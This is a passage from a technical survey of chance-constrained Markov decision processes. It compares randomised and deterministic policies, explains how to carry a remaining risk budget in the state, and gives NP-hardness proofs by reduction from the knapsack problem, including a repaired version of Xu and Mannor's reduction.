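$$R^*\le R_++\lambda_+(\Delta-\rho_+),\qquad R^*\le R_-+\lambda_-(\Delta-\rho_-).$$

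Averaging them with weights $p$ and $1-p$ gives the error bound of Schmid and colleagues for the mixture's reward $R_{\text{mix}}$ after $M$ rounds:

$$R^*-R_{\text{mix}}\ \le\ p(1-p)(\lambda_+-\lambda_-)(\rho_--\rho_+)\ \le\ \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{4\cdot 2^M}.$$

In the example, the sharper bound in the middle is 3.1 after two rounds and falls below 0.01 after eleven. In one of their vehicle problems, Schmid and colleagues needed 20 rounds to guarantee an error of at most one millionth. Each round is one backward induction with the flag.

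Bisection gets arbitrarily close to the optimum but may never reach it. In their later paper, Schmid and colleagues use two linear programs to obtain an exact solution when states and actions are finite. The first treats $\lambda$ as a variable alongside the values of the augmented states and returns the optimal $\lambda$. The values it gives for states other than the starting state may be wrong, so the second program recomputes them with $\lambda$ fixed. The planner then finds the lowest-cost and the safest of the policies that are optimal for this $\lambda$ and mixes them.

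They tested the method on a vehicle that moves for 15 steps on an 11 × 11 grid. The table gives each policy's expected cost, with its probability of success in brackets.

| Task | Required success | Cheapest optimal policy at the price | Safest optimal policy at the price | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay safe | 90% | 3.63 (90.00%) | 3.63 (90.00%) | 3.63 (90.00%) |
| Reach a target | 60% | 10.45 (51.72%) | 13.57 (64.04%) | 12.55 (60.00%) |
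| Reach a target safely | 25% | 9.30 (24.68%) | 9.93 (25.66%) | 9.51 (25.00%) |

The guarantee applies to the grid, but when Schmid and colleagues simulated the original continuous vehicle, the mixture for reaching a target succeeded only 55.81% of the time. A planner who needs 60% in practice would have to use a finer grid or set a higher required probability.

### Flipping a coin in every state

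*Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that appears to need neither a flag nor a penalty. It gives a Bellman equation for chance-constrained processes and an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and chooses between two actions by flipping a weighted coin.

Their constraint is different, however. It requires

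$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi\big(S_{k+1},\dots,S_{k+T}\notin F\mid S_k=s\big)\ge 1-\Delta\qquad\text{for every safe state }s .$$

The bound covers the next $T$ steps and is applied anew at every step while the run is safe. A run therefore cannot use up its permitted risk, and a low risk on one branch cannot offset a high risk on another. After a failure, the constraint does not apply until the run is safe again. Shen and colleagues also consider only policies that depend on the current state alone, so "optimal" means the best of those. Their result is consistent with the need for a flag under a whole-run bound.

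Applying their constraint to the three-state example with Δ = 1/6 limits the risk separately in each state. The policy can always take the risk in state 1, but only with probability 5/6 in state 2 and 5/9 in state 3. It earns 70, less than the best deterministic policy under the whole-run bound, and has to randomise in two states instead of one. Over a long run, the renewed constraint can be much looser than a whole-run bound. With Δ = 1% and $T=10$, a run of 100 steps may fail with probability up to $1-0.99^{10}$, about 9.6%.

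Even for this constraint, the proof of the Bellman equation has a gap. The equation sets the action probabilities in one state so that the constraint holds there, with the policy fixed in all other states. The proof assumes that the constraint still holds in those other states, but a riskier action in one state also raises the risk in every state that leads to it.

For example, let Δ = 0.1 and $T=2$. From state $u$, the run fails with probability 0.05 and otherwise moves to state $v$. In $v$, a risky action earns 100 and fails with probability 0.1, while a safe action earns nothing. Nothing more can happen after that. The constraint in $v$ allows the risky action every time, so the Bellman equation gives $v$ a value of 100. But the constraint in $u$ requires $0.95(1-0.1q)\ge0.9$, where $q$ is the probability of the risky action in $v$. This limits $q$ to about 0.53, so the true value of $v$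 is about 53.

The algorithm that Shen and colleagues actually run solves yet another problem, because it bounds the failure probability averaged over starting states. It combines two trained policies with a fixed weight, which is the mixed policy of the convex hull. As written, however, it draws a new random number at every step, and the averages in their theory require a single draw before the run. If one policy passes an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, a new draw at every step could steer the vehicle into the obstacle, whereas a single draw is safe because the vehicle follows the same policy throughout.

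Whether randomising helps under a renewed constraint also depends on when the planner checks the constraint. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) requires a cost limit to hold again after every later history and proves that some deterministic policy is then optimal. A history includes the randomly selected action, so each possible action has to be acceptable by itself, and the planner loses nothing by choosing the best one. Shen and colleagues check the constraint before the action is selected, so a safe action can compensate for a risky one.

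### What determinism costs

Many researchers reject randomised policies anyway. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. Dolgov and Durfee (2005), in *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs*, find deterministic policies where earlier methods could find only randomised ones. They use a mixed integer program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Rodrigues Quemel e Assis Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO*, search directly for the best deterministic policy under a chance constraint when the planner only partly observes the state. Yi, Lu and Wu (2026), in *On the Optimal Deterministic Policy Learning in Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, simulate every deterministic policy that chooses actions from the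 current state alone and keep those that appear to satisfy the constraint. With two actions per state, there are 1,024 such policies for ten states and more than $10^{30}$ for a hundred.

Under a bound on unsafe-state failure, linear programming finds the best randomised policy in polynomial time, while finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard. Linear programming can still be slow when there are very many states. Ayton and Williams report that their approximate search for deterministic policies runs tens to hundreds of times faster than linear programming and loses a few percent of the reward on average.

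Requiring a deterministic policy often loses little reward. *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (2022) compares randomised and deterministic policies under a limit on expected cost. It finds a negligible difference in most cases and a substantial one in a few, and notes that medical decision-makers often prefer a deterministic policy even if it is worse. Schmid and colleagues' vehicle results also suggest a modest loss. The safest policy at the optimal Lagrange multiplier is deterministic and satisfies the bound. Its cost is 8% higher than the mixture's for reaching a target, 4% higher for reaching it safely and the same for staying safe. These figures are upper limits on the loss, because there may be a better deterministic policy that is not optimal for any multiplier.

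The loss from using a deterministic policy tends to be small when a run can involve many minor decisions, because the optimal policy randomises only one of them. Suppose the example had 100 copies of each of its three states, all equally likely. The best randomised policy would still earn 80, but the best deterministic one would earn 79.9 instead of 73.3. When one decision dominates, the loss can be large. The rover that must choose between the cliff edge and the inland track takes 6.9 measurements on average if it randomises and four if it does not. In a simulation by Shen and colleagues, a vehicle could go between dangerous regions or around them. With a permitted failure probability of 17%, the randomised policy's mean reward was 1.83, compared with 0.87 for the deterministic one. They obtained both policies with a heuristic, so part of this difference may come from the training. The advantage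 disappeared at a permitted failure probability of about 22%, when the deterministic policy could also go between the regions.

In some continuous problems, deterministic policies can do as well as randomised ones. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) reports a theorem for processes in which every individual state has probability zero, both at the start and after any move. For every policy in such a process, some deterministic policy that uses only the current state has the same expected costs. The randomness of the state replaces the randomness of the policy. If a rover's exact position is random, for instance, the policy can take the risk in some positions and avoid it in others that are almost identical. An engineer who dislikes randomised policies because they are hard to explain may dislike this deterministic one for the same reason.

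The objection about the self-driving car applies to random choices during a run. With a mixed policy, operators can draw the plan before launch, inspect it and repeat it if necessary, which answers the complaints about reliability and interpretation. But if the draw sends the rover along the cliff edge, the operators know before launch that this mission has a 2% chance of failure, although the limit was 1%. The mixed policy meets the limit only if the chance of failure is calculated before the draw. That is acceptable to an operator who answers for the failure rate of many missions, but not to one who has to certify each mission separately.

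## Carrying the remaining risk budget as part of the state

A deterministic policy cannot randomize over whether to take a risk, but it can take the risk after some histories and avoid it after others. If chance determines which history occurs, this has much the same effect as randomizing.

Suppose a fair coin sends the run left or right. Both routes are safe and lead to state $m$, where a risky action earns 10 and fails with probability 0.2, while a safe action earns nothing. The bound on the failure probability is Δ = 0.1. As in the earlier example with states $a$, $b$ and $c$, a deterministic Markov policy must choose the safe action and earns 0. A deterministic policy that takes the risky action only after going left fails with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and earns 5 on average. A Markov policy that takes the risky action with probability 0.5 has the same failure probability and average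 earnings. The route doesn't affect what can happen in $m$, so the history-dependent policy uses history only as a source of randomness.

Both routes have the same failure flag and accumulated cost, but they differ in the remaining risk budget, which is the failure probability the policy may still use. In $m$ this budget is 0.2 after left and 0 after right, and their average is Δ.

A deterministic policy that uses the history in place of a coin flip is limited to the probabilities the process produces. If the run went left with probability 0.3, taking the risk after left would use 0.06 of the bound and earn 3. Taking it after right would use 0.14, which exceeds the bound. A randomised policy would still earn 5. Longer histories give a finer choice of probabilities but need more memory. *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* (Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues, 2019) describes a process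 in which the policy must reach one goal with probability at least $0.5^k$ and another with probability at least $1-0.5^k$. A randomised policy can do this without memory. A deterministic policy can do it by counting $k$ steps before it changes its action, and any deterministic policy that meets both requirements needs at least $k$ memory states.

A deterministic policy needs to track its remaining budget only if several histories lead to the same state at the same step and the best policy acts differently depending on which one occurred. In the three-state example, only one history leads to each state, so the state determines the budget. An optimal randomised policy doesn't need the budget, because a single penalty for failure can replace it in every state.

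### A budget for every possible next state

McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, gives a general construction that makes the budget part of the state. Boutilier and Lu had already used this idea for limits on expected spending in their 2016 paper *Budget Allocation using Weakly Coupled, Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, with online advertising as their application.

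For unsafe-state failure, let $f(s,a)$ again be the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ causes the run's first failure. If runs can continue after a failure, $s$ includes the failure flag. The augmented state is the pair $(s,b)$, where $b$ is the remaining risk budget, and the run starts in $(s_0,\Delta)$. In $(s,b)$ the planner chooses an action $a$ and also a budget $b_{s'}$ for every possible next state $s'$. The choice must satisfy

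$$f(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,b_{s'}\le b .$$

If the process moves to $s'$, the new augmented state is $(s',b_{s'})$, where $b_{s'}$ is the risk budget left for the rest of the run. The immediate risk plus the average of these budgets over possible next states must not exceed the current budget. A run that has already failed needs no further budget.

Let $V_k(s,b)$ be the highest expected reward from step $k$ onward with budget $b$. At the end of the run, $V_h(s,b)$ is 0 if $b\ge0$ and $-\infty$ otherwise, which rules out negative budgets. For earlier steps,

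$$V_k(s,b)=\max_{a,\,(b_{s'})}\Big[\,r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{k+1}(s',b_{s'})\Big],$$

where the maximum covers only the choices that satisfy the constraint. If no choice does, the value is $-\infty$.

In the left–right example, $m$ is worth 10 with a budget of at least 0.2 and nothing with a smaller one. At the start, the two budgets $b_L$ and $b_R$ must satisfy $0.5\,b_L+0.5\,b_R\le0.1$. Splitting the budget evenly gives 0.1 on each side, which is too little for the risky action, so the policy earns nothing. Giving 0.2 to one side and 0 to the other earns 5, whichever side gets the 0.2.

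Delgrange and colleagues use a looser version of the same method. Their planner chooses a next memory state along with each action, from a fixed number of memory states that have no predefined meaning. They search for the best policy with a mixed integer program. McMahan's memory states are numbers with a definite meaning, which makes backward induction possible.

### Why the construction is correct

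The proof has two parts. The first shows that for every deterministic policy that satisfies the bound, the augmented process has a policy that achieves at least as much reward.

Take any deterministic policy $\pi$, which may use the full history. After a history $\tau$ that ends in state $s$, let $a$ be its action and $\rho(\tau)$ its execution risk. Then

$$\rho(\tau)=f(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\rho(\tau,a,s').$$

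The planner can copy $\pi$ by choosing the same action and giving each next state a budget equal to the execution risk of $\pi$ there. By the equation, these budgets satisfy the constraint whenever $b\ge\rho(\tau)$. For such $b$, $V_k(s,b)$ is at least the reward that $\pi$ collects after $\tau$, by backward induction on $k$. Both are zero at the end of the run. If the bound holds at step $k+1$, then copying $\pi$ at step $k$ earns the same immediate reward and at least as much afterwards.

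The policy $\pi$ may continue differently after two histories that reach the same state with the same execution risk. The augmented policy can use the better of the two continuations after both histories, because the budget covers either one. It therefore does not have to depend on the rest of the history.

The second part shows that the construction never breaks the bound. Take any policy of the augmented process whose value is not $-\infty$. From $(s,b)$ onward, it fails with probability at most $b$. This is true at the end of the run, when no further failure is possible and $b$ is not negative. If it is true at step $k+1$, then at step $k$

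$$\rho_k(s,b)=f(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\rho_{k+1}(s',b_{s'})\le f(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,b_{s'}\le b .$$

The first inequality follows from applying the statement to the next states, and the second follows from the constraint on the planner's choice. The budget starts at Δ, so the whole run fails with probability at most Δ. The best augmented policy is therefore an optimal deterministic policy for the original problem.

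McMahan proves both parts for any constraint with a suitable recursion. For example, if the constraint limits the worst possible total cost, the recursion takes a maximum over the next states instead of a weighted sum.

### A promise about the future

The failure flag and the accumulated cost depend only on what has already happened. A driver who has been on the road for 20 minutes has used 20 minutes under any plan. The risk budget limits the probability of failure over the rest of the run, and an observer who saw the run go left could not work out that the budget is 0.2 without knowing the policy.

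The remaining risk budget can rise during a run. In the example, it rises from 0.1 to 0.2 when the run goes left, although nothing has happened to make the run safer. Taking a risk also doesn't reduce the budget by exactly the amount of that risk. Suppose the budget is 0.1 and an action fails with probability 0.05 and otherwise leads to a single next state. The budget in that state can be 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053, rather than 0.05, because the run reaches that state only with probability 0.95.

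For expected costs, when each action has only one possible outcome, the largest budget the planner can promise equals the remaining balance. An action with cost $c$ gives the constraint $c+b'\le b$, so the promised budget $b'$ can be at most $b-c$. The method for discounted costs in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, which subtracts each cost from the allowance, would then also track the promised budget.

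When outcomes are random, the policy has to follow the promised budget, even if that is more or less than the amount left. Boutilier and Lu simulated 1,000 customers of an advertiser with a limit on expected spending. One policy passed on the promised budgets, while another replaced them after each step with the money left from that customer's original allocation. With a total budget of 1,000, the first policy had an expected value of 8,210 and the second averaged 4,106. With a total budget of 10,000, the figures were 18,110 and 6,329. These policies could randomise, but a deterministic policy has to pass budgets on in the same way.

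The difference almost disappeared in a larger model with 451,582 states, which Boutilier and Lu estimated from an advertiser's records. Customers in that model behaved largely at random and responded little to the adverts, so it hardly mattered how the policy spread its spending.

A policy that passes on the planned budgets can exceed the limit in individual cases. In one simulation of the smaller problem with an average budget of 10 per customer, the policy overspent on 32.7% of the customers. An advertiser can accept that, because savings on the others make up for it. But in the left–right example, a mission that has gone left fails with probability 0.2, twice the permitted figure. For an operator who must certify each mission separately, using history in place of a coin flip is therefore no better than a mixed policy.

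### Why cost limits need both records

When failure means exceeding a cost limit, the planner needs the accumulated cost to calculate an action's risk, and the remaining risk budget to decide whether that risk is acceptable. McMahan's construction therefore starts from a process whose states include the accumulated cost $x$, and adds the risk budget $b$ to get $(s,x,b)$. Failure is counted only at the last step, where $f$ is the probability that the final total cost exceeds the limit.

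Suppose the driver with 60 minutes reaches a last junction by one of three routes. Half of all runs arrive after 20 minutes. The other half arrive after 45 minutes, equally often from the left and from the right. The main road takes 10 minutes and gives no reward. A scenic road gives a reward of 10. It takes 10 minutes with probability 0.8 and 30 minutes otherwise. The driver may be late with probability at most 0.05.

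| Route to the junction | Share of runs | Minutes used | Risk of the scenic road | Budget | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.50 | 20 | 0 | 0 | scenic |
| Slow, from the left | 0.25 | 45 | 0.2 | 0.2 | scenic |
| Slow, from the right | 0.25 | 45 | 0.2 | 0 | main |

This policy earns 7.5 and uses the whole bound, since 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. The two slow routes have the same accumulated cost but need different choices. The fast route and the slow route from the right also need different choices, even though they have the same budget. A deterministic policy that used only the state and the accumulated cost would have to avoid the scenic road on both slow routes and would earn 5.

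McMahan also gives a version for a cost limit that applies throughout the run. But its formula adds 1 for every step where the total cost is over the limit, so it overstates the failure probability, just as a sum over unsafe steps does.

If the limit must hold with certainty, the planner does not need to track a risk budget. With Δ = 0, a positive budget for any possible next state would break the constraint, so every budget is zero. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies limits that must hold with certainty at every step. In this setting, the planner can track the accumulated cost alone and reject every action that would take it over the limit, and a deterministic policy does as well as any randomised one.

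### How many budgets there are

A risk budget can be any number between 0 and 1, so a table cannot list every possible value. *ProSh* (2025), a reinforcement learning method, instead treats the budget as a continuous part of the state. Its policy assigns a risk value to every available action, and the process then distributes that risk among the possible next states.

An exact table needs entries only for the budgets at which the best reward changes. With deterministic policies, $V_k(s,b)$ is a step function of $b$, because there are finitely many policies and each has a fixed risk. Boutilier and Lu call a budget useful if the best reward is lower at every smaller budget. In state $m$, the useful budgets are 0 and 0.2.

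The number of useful budgets can grow very quickly as the planner works backward. Any combination of useful budgets in the next states may produce a new useful budget in the current one. McMahan's upper limit on the number of budgets for a state at the start is

$$|A|^{\,1+|S|+|S|^2+\dots+|S|^{h-1}} .$$

For ten states, two actions and ten steps, this is two to the power of 1,111,111,111. The exponent is the number of situations in which a history-dependent policy may have to choose an action.

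Boutilier and Lu give a much smaller limit on the number of useful budgets, of the order of $(|A|d)^h$ for $d$ possible next states, but their own recursion allows more. With two actions, two next states and four steps, their formula gives 256. A policy may face 15 separate decisions in that case, which gives up to $2^{15}=32{,}768$ useful budgets.

Real problems may need far fewer budget levels than the worst case, though the number can still be large. Boutilier and Lu exactly solved an advertising problem with 15 states and 50 steps, allowing randomised policies, and the reward as a function of the budget had an average of 3,066 line segments per state. Deterministic policies need at least as many levels, because randomising between two budgets can make the levels between them unnecessary.

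### The knapsack inside one update

A single step of backward induction can be hard even if each state has only a few useful budgets, because the planner has to choose a budget for every possible next state at once. With $N$ budgets per state and $n$ next states, there are $N^n$ combinations for each action.

McMahan points out that two budgets per next state are enough to turn this choice into a knapsack problem. Suppose next state $i$ has probability $p_i$ and is worth $v_i$ with a budget of at least $w_i$ and nothing with less. The planner then chooses the set $I$ of next states that receive their full budget:

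$$\max_I\ \sum_{i\in I}p_i v_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i\in I}p_i w_i\le b-f(s,a).$$

In this knapsack problem, the items are the next states, the weights are their probability-weighted risks, and the limit is the budget that remains after the immediate risk. The three-state example has this form, with useful budgets of 0 and 0.1 for the first next state, 0 and 0.2 for the second, and 0 and 0.3 for the third. In units of one thirtieth, the weights are 1, 2 and 3, and the limit for Δ = 1/6 is 5. The values are 20, 33.3 and 40.

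This difficulty is separate from the number of budgets. It comes from how many next states an action can lead to.

### Choosing the budgets one at a time

McMahan solves the update by choosing the budgets one after another, as if the next states were themselves steps in time. Number the next states $1,\dots,n$ and fix an action $a$. Let $G_i(u)$ be the highest reward obtainable from next states $i$ to $n$ if the earlier ones have already used an amount $u$ of the budget. After the last next state, the planner checks the constraint:

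$$G_{n+1}(u)=\begin{cases}0&\text{if } f(s,a)+u\le b,\\-\infty&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Before that, for each $i$,

$$G_i(u)=\max_{\beta}\Big[\,p_i\,V_{k+1}(i,\beta)+G_{i+1}(u+p_i\beta)\Big],$$

where $\beta$ runs through the useful budgets of next state $i$. The planner calculates $r(s,a)+G_1(0)$ for each action and takes the best.

In the three-state example, state 3 can receive its full budget only if states 1 and 2 have together used at most 2 of the 5 units, so $G_3(u)$ is 40 for $u=0$, 1 or 2 and zero for $u=3$. State 2 can receive either nothing or 2 units. If state 1 has used nothing, giving state 2 its 2 units earns 33.3 + 40 = 73.3. If state 1 has used 1 unit, giving state 2 its 2 units would leave too little for state 3, and the best total is 40 from state 3 alone. Giving state 1 nothing therefore earns 73.3 in total, while giving it 1 unit earns 20 + 40 = 60. The planner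 chooses the first option, which takes the risk in states 2 and 3.

The method works because later choices depend on earlier ones only through their sum. The amount $u$ plays the same role as the accumulated cost in a cost-limited run, except that it accumulates over alternative futures rather than over time.

The saving is trivial with three next states. With 100 copies of each state, all equally likely, there are $2^{300}$ combinations of budgets, or about $2\times10^{90}$. But the weighted risks are 1, 2 or 3 units of one three-thousandth, so their sum is a whole number of units from 0 to 600. The planner needs at most 601 entries for each of the 300 next states and compares two budgets in each entry. In general, the work for one action is about the number of next states times the number of possible sums times the number of budgets per state. McMahan finds the possible sums with a preliminary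 forward pass, so the table contains only those sums.

The method fails when nearly every combination gives a different sum, which can also happen with accumulated costs. In that case, McMahan rounds both the sums and the budgets, which means slightly exceeding the bound. Boutilier and Lu show that none of this is necessary if the planner may randomise between budgets, because the greedy method for items that can be cut then solves the update exactly.

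### Promising reward instead of risk

In an earlier paper, *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, McMahan reversed the roles of reward and risk. The augmented state there is $(s,v)$, where $v$ is the reward that the policy must still earn on average. The planner chooses an action and a demand $v_{s'}$ for each next state such that

$$r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v_{s'}\ge v,$$

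and looks for the policy that meets the demand at the lowest cost. For unsafe-state failure, that cost is the failure probability. The answer to the original problem is the largest demand at the start that the planner can meet with a risk of at most Δ.

In the left–right example, a demand of 5 at the start can become 10 after left and 0 after right, which requires a risk of 0.1. Demands of 5 on both sides would require a risk of 0.2, because only the risky action earns anything in $m$. Any starting demand above 5 also requires a risk of 0.2, so the planner can achieve at most 5 within the risk budget.

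The reversed version has the same two difficulties. There may be exponentially many demands, and choosing them for all the next states at once is again a knapsack problem, which McMahan again solves one next state at a time. The reversed version is safer when the planner has to round, because errors in the promised reward only reduce the reward, whereas errors in a risk budget can violate the risk bound.

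## Proofs of NP-hardness by reduction from the knapsack problem

A proof that planning is hard has to turn an arbitrary knapsack problem into a decision process whose policies give the answer. McMahan's method solves a knapsack problem in every update, but this does not prove hardness, because another method might avoid the knapsack problem.

In each process below, the planner decides once for each of $n$ items whether to take it or skip it. Item $i$ has value $v_i$ and weight $w_i$, the weight limit is $W$ and the target value is $V$, all whole numbers. For a set $I$ of items, $w(I)$ is the total weight and $v(I)$ the total value. The weight represents a risk in some proofs and a cost in others, which determines the policies and the definition of failure that each proof covers.

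### One branch for each item

Khonji, Jasour and Williams showed in *Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP* (2019) that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even with only two decisions per run. Their paper is mainly about planners who see the state only partly, but this result also holds when the planner sees it fully. A general version of the three-state example proves it.

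We first remove every item heavier than $W$, since no solution can contain it. The start state has one action, which leads to each of $n$ states with probability $1/n$. In state $i$, skipping item $i$ earns nothing and is safe. Taking it earns $v_i$ and leads to an unsafe state with probability $w_i/W$. The bound on the failure probability is $\Delta=1/n$, and the question is whether some policy has an expected reward of at least $V/n$.

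If a deterministic policy takes exactly the items in $I$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}]=\frac{v(I)}{n},\qquad \Pr(\text{failure})=\frac1n\sum_{i\in I}\frac{w_i}{W}=\frac{w(I)}{nW}.$$

The failure probability is at most $1/n$ exactly when $w(I)\le W$, and the reward is at least $V/n$ exactly when $v(I)\ge V$. A policy that meets both bounds therefore exists exactly when the knapsack problem has a solution. Each fraction $w_i/W$ can be written using just the digits of $w_i$ and $W$, so the construction takes polynomial time.

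The earlier knapsack has a limit of 10, one item of weight 6 and value 7, and two items of weight 5 and value 5. Taking these items fails with probability 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 respectively, and Δ is 1/3. A policy that takes the two lighter items fails with probability exactly 1/3 and earns 10/3. Replacing one of them with the heavy item would raise the failure probability to 0.367, which exceeds Δ.

The proof covers history-dependent deterministic policies as well as Markov ones, because only one history leads to each state. The problem is just as hard under the stricter condition of Ono and colleagues, because a run visits at most one unsafe state and the sum in Boole's inequality therefore equals the failure probability. The same argument also applies to a bound on expected cost if taking item $i$ incurs a cost of $w_i$ instead of a risk of failure.

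The reduction also works with a small Δ, because dividing Δ and every failure probability by 1,000 leaves the comparison unchanged. When the horizon is two, however, the reduction needs an action with many possible next states. If every action has at most ten, a policy makes at most eleven decisions, and a planner can try all the combinations in polynomial time. A series of fair coin flips can replace the first step, which leaves two next states per action but lengthens the run to about $\log_2 n$ steps.

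For Markov policies, the question is also in NP, because we can compute a policy's reward and failure probability from its table with two backward passes, provided that the horizon is not exponentially long. Finding the best deterministic Markov policy under an unsafe-state constraint is therefore neither easier nor harder than the knapsack problem, up to polynomial factors.

Randomising removes the difficulty. If the policy takes item $i$ with probability $x_i$, the planner has to solve

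$$\max\ \frac1n\sum_i v_i x_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i w_i x_i\le W,\quad 0\le x_i\le1 .$$

This is again the easy version of the knapsack problem, in which items can be cut. In the example, the best randomised policy always takes the heavy item and takes one of the others with probability 0.8, earning 11/3 instead of 10/3. A linear program finds the best randomised policy in polynomial time, so no proof of this kind could cover randomised policies unless P = NP.

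### One run past all the items

Xu and Mannor present the items one at a time in a single run. In state $s_i$, skipping item $i$ earns nothing and leads to the next state. Taking it earns $v_i$, and the run then continues to the next state with probability $2^{-w_i}$. Otherwise it enters a bad state, where a penalty larger than all the values combined makes the final total negative. The question is whether some policy earns a total of at least $V$ with probability at least $2^{-W}$.

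A run that takes the items in $I$ survives with probability

$$\prod_{i\in I}2^{-w_i}=2^{-w(I)} .$$

Survival probabilities multiply along the run, so a policy that picks the items in $I$ survives with probability $2^{-w(I)}$. The run succeeds only if it survives and the items in $I$ have total value at least $V$. A policy that succeeds with probability at least $2^{-W}$ therefore exists exactly when some set $I$ has $v(I)\ge V$ and $w(I)\le W$.

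The items can be thought of as shortcuts on a drive to the airport. Shortcut $i$ saves $v_i$ minutes but may end in a breakdown, and the driver has to save $V$ minutes to catch the plane. In this version, all costs can be non-negative. Skipping shortcut $i$ has cost $v_i$, a breakdown has a cost greater than $\sum_i v_i$, and the limit on the total cost is $\sum_i v_i-V$.

Xu and Mannor prove hardness for six classes of policies. A policy may use the state and time step alone, may also use the running total of rewards, or may use the whole history, and in each case it may be deterministic or randomised. Memory makes no difference in this chain because, under a deterministic policy, every run that survives to $s_i$ has made the same choices and collected the same rewards. Randomising makes no difference either, because it cannot raise the maximum probability of reaching a target.

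This proof concerns whether any policy meets the required success probability. Xu and Mannor point out that a planner for the chance-constrained problem has to answer this question before looking for a good policy. Even finding a feasible policy is therefore NP-hard when the chance constraint is on cost overruns.

### How many digits the probabilities need

This proof has a difficulty that Xu and Mannor do not discuss. The objection is this report's own rather than a published correction, but it takes only a few lines to check.

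A reduction must be computable in polynomial time. The weight $w_i$ has about $\log_2 w_i$ binary digits, but when $2^{-w_i}$ is written as an ordinary fraction, its denominator has $w_i+1$. For example, a weight of one trillion has thirteen decimal digits, while $2^{1{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ has about 301 billion. Writing down the decision process can therefore take exponential time.

A reduction from knapsack problems with small weights would not prove hardness, because those problems can be solved in polynomial time. Splitting the risk of item $i$ into $w_i$ fair coin flips would not work either, because the run would then need $w_i$ extra steps.

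The proof is correct if the input format lets the planner specify probabilities, including the required success probability $2^{-W}$, as powers of two by giving only the exponent. This format is unusual for a decision process. Double-precision arithmetic is similar, but it cannot represent positive numbers below $2^{-1074}$, so it only allows knapsack problems with a limit of at most 1,074, which are easy.

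The theorem still holds. *The Odds of Staying on Budget* (Haase and Kiefer, 2014), a software verification study of cost limits, uses the usual format for probabilities, which is ratios of whole numbers written in binary. To prove a different theorem, Haase and Kiefer make certain probabilities proportional to a cost by setting them to $k/M$, where $k$ is the cost and $M$ is a very large number. The probability that at least one of several such events happens is then almost equal to the sum of their probabilities.

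The same idea repairs Xu and Mannor's reduction. This adaptation is also original, so the full argument follows. Let $S$ be the sum of all the weights, which is at least 1 in any interesting problem, and let $M=S^2$. Replace the survival probability $2^{-w_i}$ with $1-w_i/M$, and ask for a success probability of at least $1-W/M$. If the policy takes the items in $I$, the survival probability satisfies

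$$1-\frac{w(I)}{M}\ \le\ \prod_{i\in I}\Big(1-\frac{w_i}{M}\Big)\ \le\ 1-\frac{w(I)}{M}+\frac{S^2}{2M^2}.$$

The lower limit follows from Boole's inequality. The upper limit adds back the probability that two breakdowns would both have happened, summed over all pairs. Because $M=S^2$, this sum is at most $S^2/(2M^2)=1/(2M)$.

If $w(I)\le W$, the survival probability is at least $1-W/M$, as required. If $w(I)>W$, then $w(I)\ge W+1$, because the weights are whole numbers. The survival probability is then at most

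$$1-\frac{W+1}{M}+\frac{1}{2M}=1-\frac{W+\tfrac12}{M},$$

which is too low. The rest of Xu and Mannor's proof is unchanged, and $M$ has only about twice as many digits as $S$. Finding a feasible policy is therefore NP-hard for all six classes with ordinary fractions too.

For the driver, suppose three shortcuts save 7, 5 and 5 minutes and have weights 6, 5 and 5. Then $S=16$ and $M=256$, so the risks of a breakdown are 2.34%, 1.95% and 1.95%. A weight limit of 10 becomes a risk limit of Δ = 10/256, or 3.91%. A driver who needs to save ten minutes can take the two five-minute shortcuts with a risk of 3.87%. Taking the seven-minute shortcut and one of the others would save twelve minutes, but the risk would be 4.25%, which is above the limit.

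The repaired version also has a more realistic bound. In the original, a weight limit of 10 requires a success probability of only 1/1,024, so a policy may fail more than 99.9% of the time.

### Hardness without any choice

For cost overruns, even checking a given policy can be hard. Suppose a run has $n$ steps and step $i$ costs either $w_i$ or nothing, with probability 1/2 each. There is only one action, so the planner has nothing to decide. Each set of items corresponds to one possible run, and all $2^n$ runs are equally likely. If $N(W)$ is the number of sets with total weight at most $W$, then

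$$\Pr(\text{total cost}\le W)=\frac{N(W)}{2^n}.$$

Suppose a fast algorithm could decide whether this probability is at least a given number. Binary search over the thresholds $k/2^n$ would then find $N(W)$ in about $n$ calls to the algorithm, and about $n$ more would find $N(W-1)$. The difference $N(W)-N(W-1)$ is the number of sets that weigh exactly $W$, so it is positive exactly when the subset-sum problem has a solution.

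This argument is a Turing reduction that uses the algorithm many times, whereas the reductions above use it once. It still shows that the algorithm cannot run in polynomial time unless P = NP. All its probabilities are 1/2, so they are short to write down.

Haase and Kiefer prove the stronger result that, for processes without loops or choices, deciding whether the cost stays within a limit with at least a given probability is complete for the class PP, again under Turing reductions. A problem is in PP, which includes all of NP, if some randomised polynomial-time algorithm accepts an input with probability at least one half exactly when the answer is yes. This problem belongs to PP because such an algorithm can simulate one run, add up the costs and accept if the total is within the limit.

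According to Haase and Kiefer, NP-hardness already followed from a 2005 paper by Laroussinie and Sproston on a related model. Some work on the complexity of cost limits therefore existed, in a different field, when Xu and Mannor wrote in 2011. When the planner has choices, Haase and Kiefer's cost problem becomes even harder. It is PSPACE-complete without loops and EXPTIME-complete with them.

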